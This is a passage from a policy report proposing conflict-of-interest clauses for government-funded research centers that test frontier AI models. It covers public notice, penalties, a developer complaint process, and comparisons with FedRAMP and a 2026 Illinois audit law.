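A clause requiring public notice of the conflict would probably be the least burdensome. The notice would name the developer and the tie, explain why the agency accepted the conflict, and describe any safeguards. It could omit test results and individual testers' finances. If the test's existence were classified, the sponsor could delay the public notice but still tell the developers involved.

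Some developers might refuse to give the center access to their models after reading that its parent earned money from a rival. That objection would be reasonable, and a developer would probably cooperate even less if it discovered the tie after the test.

#### Penalties for breaking the clauses

The agreement would also need a penalty that affects the operator. A sponsor could withhold part of the operator's fee, similar to what the inspector general asked the Energy Department to consider after the Sandia inquiry. However, GAO reported in 2008 that MIT's contract to run Lincoln Laboratory paid no fee. If an operator earns no fee, the sponsor could require it to pay for a second laboratory to repeat the test.

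A developer should have a way to trigger this penalty. The agreement could let any developer whose model the center tested submit a written complaint, and require an official outside the sponsoring office to reply within 30 days. The complaint would have to include evidence of a conflict, not just an objection to a low score, and the developer could not veto the result.

### Comparison with FedRAMP and Illinois

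Under FedRAMP, the cloud-security program that Liu uses as a model, a cloud company normally chooses and pays its own assessor, a payment that the clause on money would ban. To keep assessors independent, FedRAMP instead relies on an outside body to accredit them, and it generally bars a firm from assessing a cloud service if it has advised the company on that service.

The ban on advising and then assessing the same customer would suit an FFRDC well, because it would stop a laboratory from helping a developer build a safeguard and then judging whether it worked. Outside accreditation could also help, because an FFRDC otherwise answers mainly to its sponsor. But an accreditor would need people who understand both dangerous capabilities and classified testing, and many of them probably already work for the centers or the developers.

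An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, an auditor could lose a client by being too strict. A government-funded FFRDC under the proposed clauses would not have that problem, though its sponsor could still influence it.

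The Illinois law could also create a new conflict for FFRDCs. From 2028, a parent organization might want to sell audits to the companies whose models its center tests for the federal government. The exclusion clause should name these audits, and a sponsor would have to negotiate it in 2027 to have it in place before the market develops.
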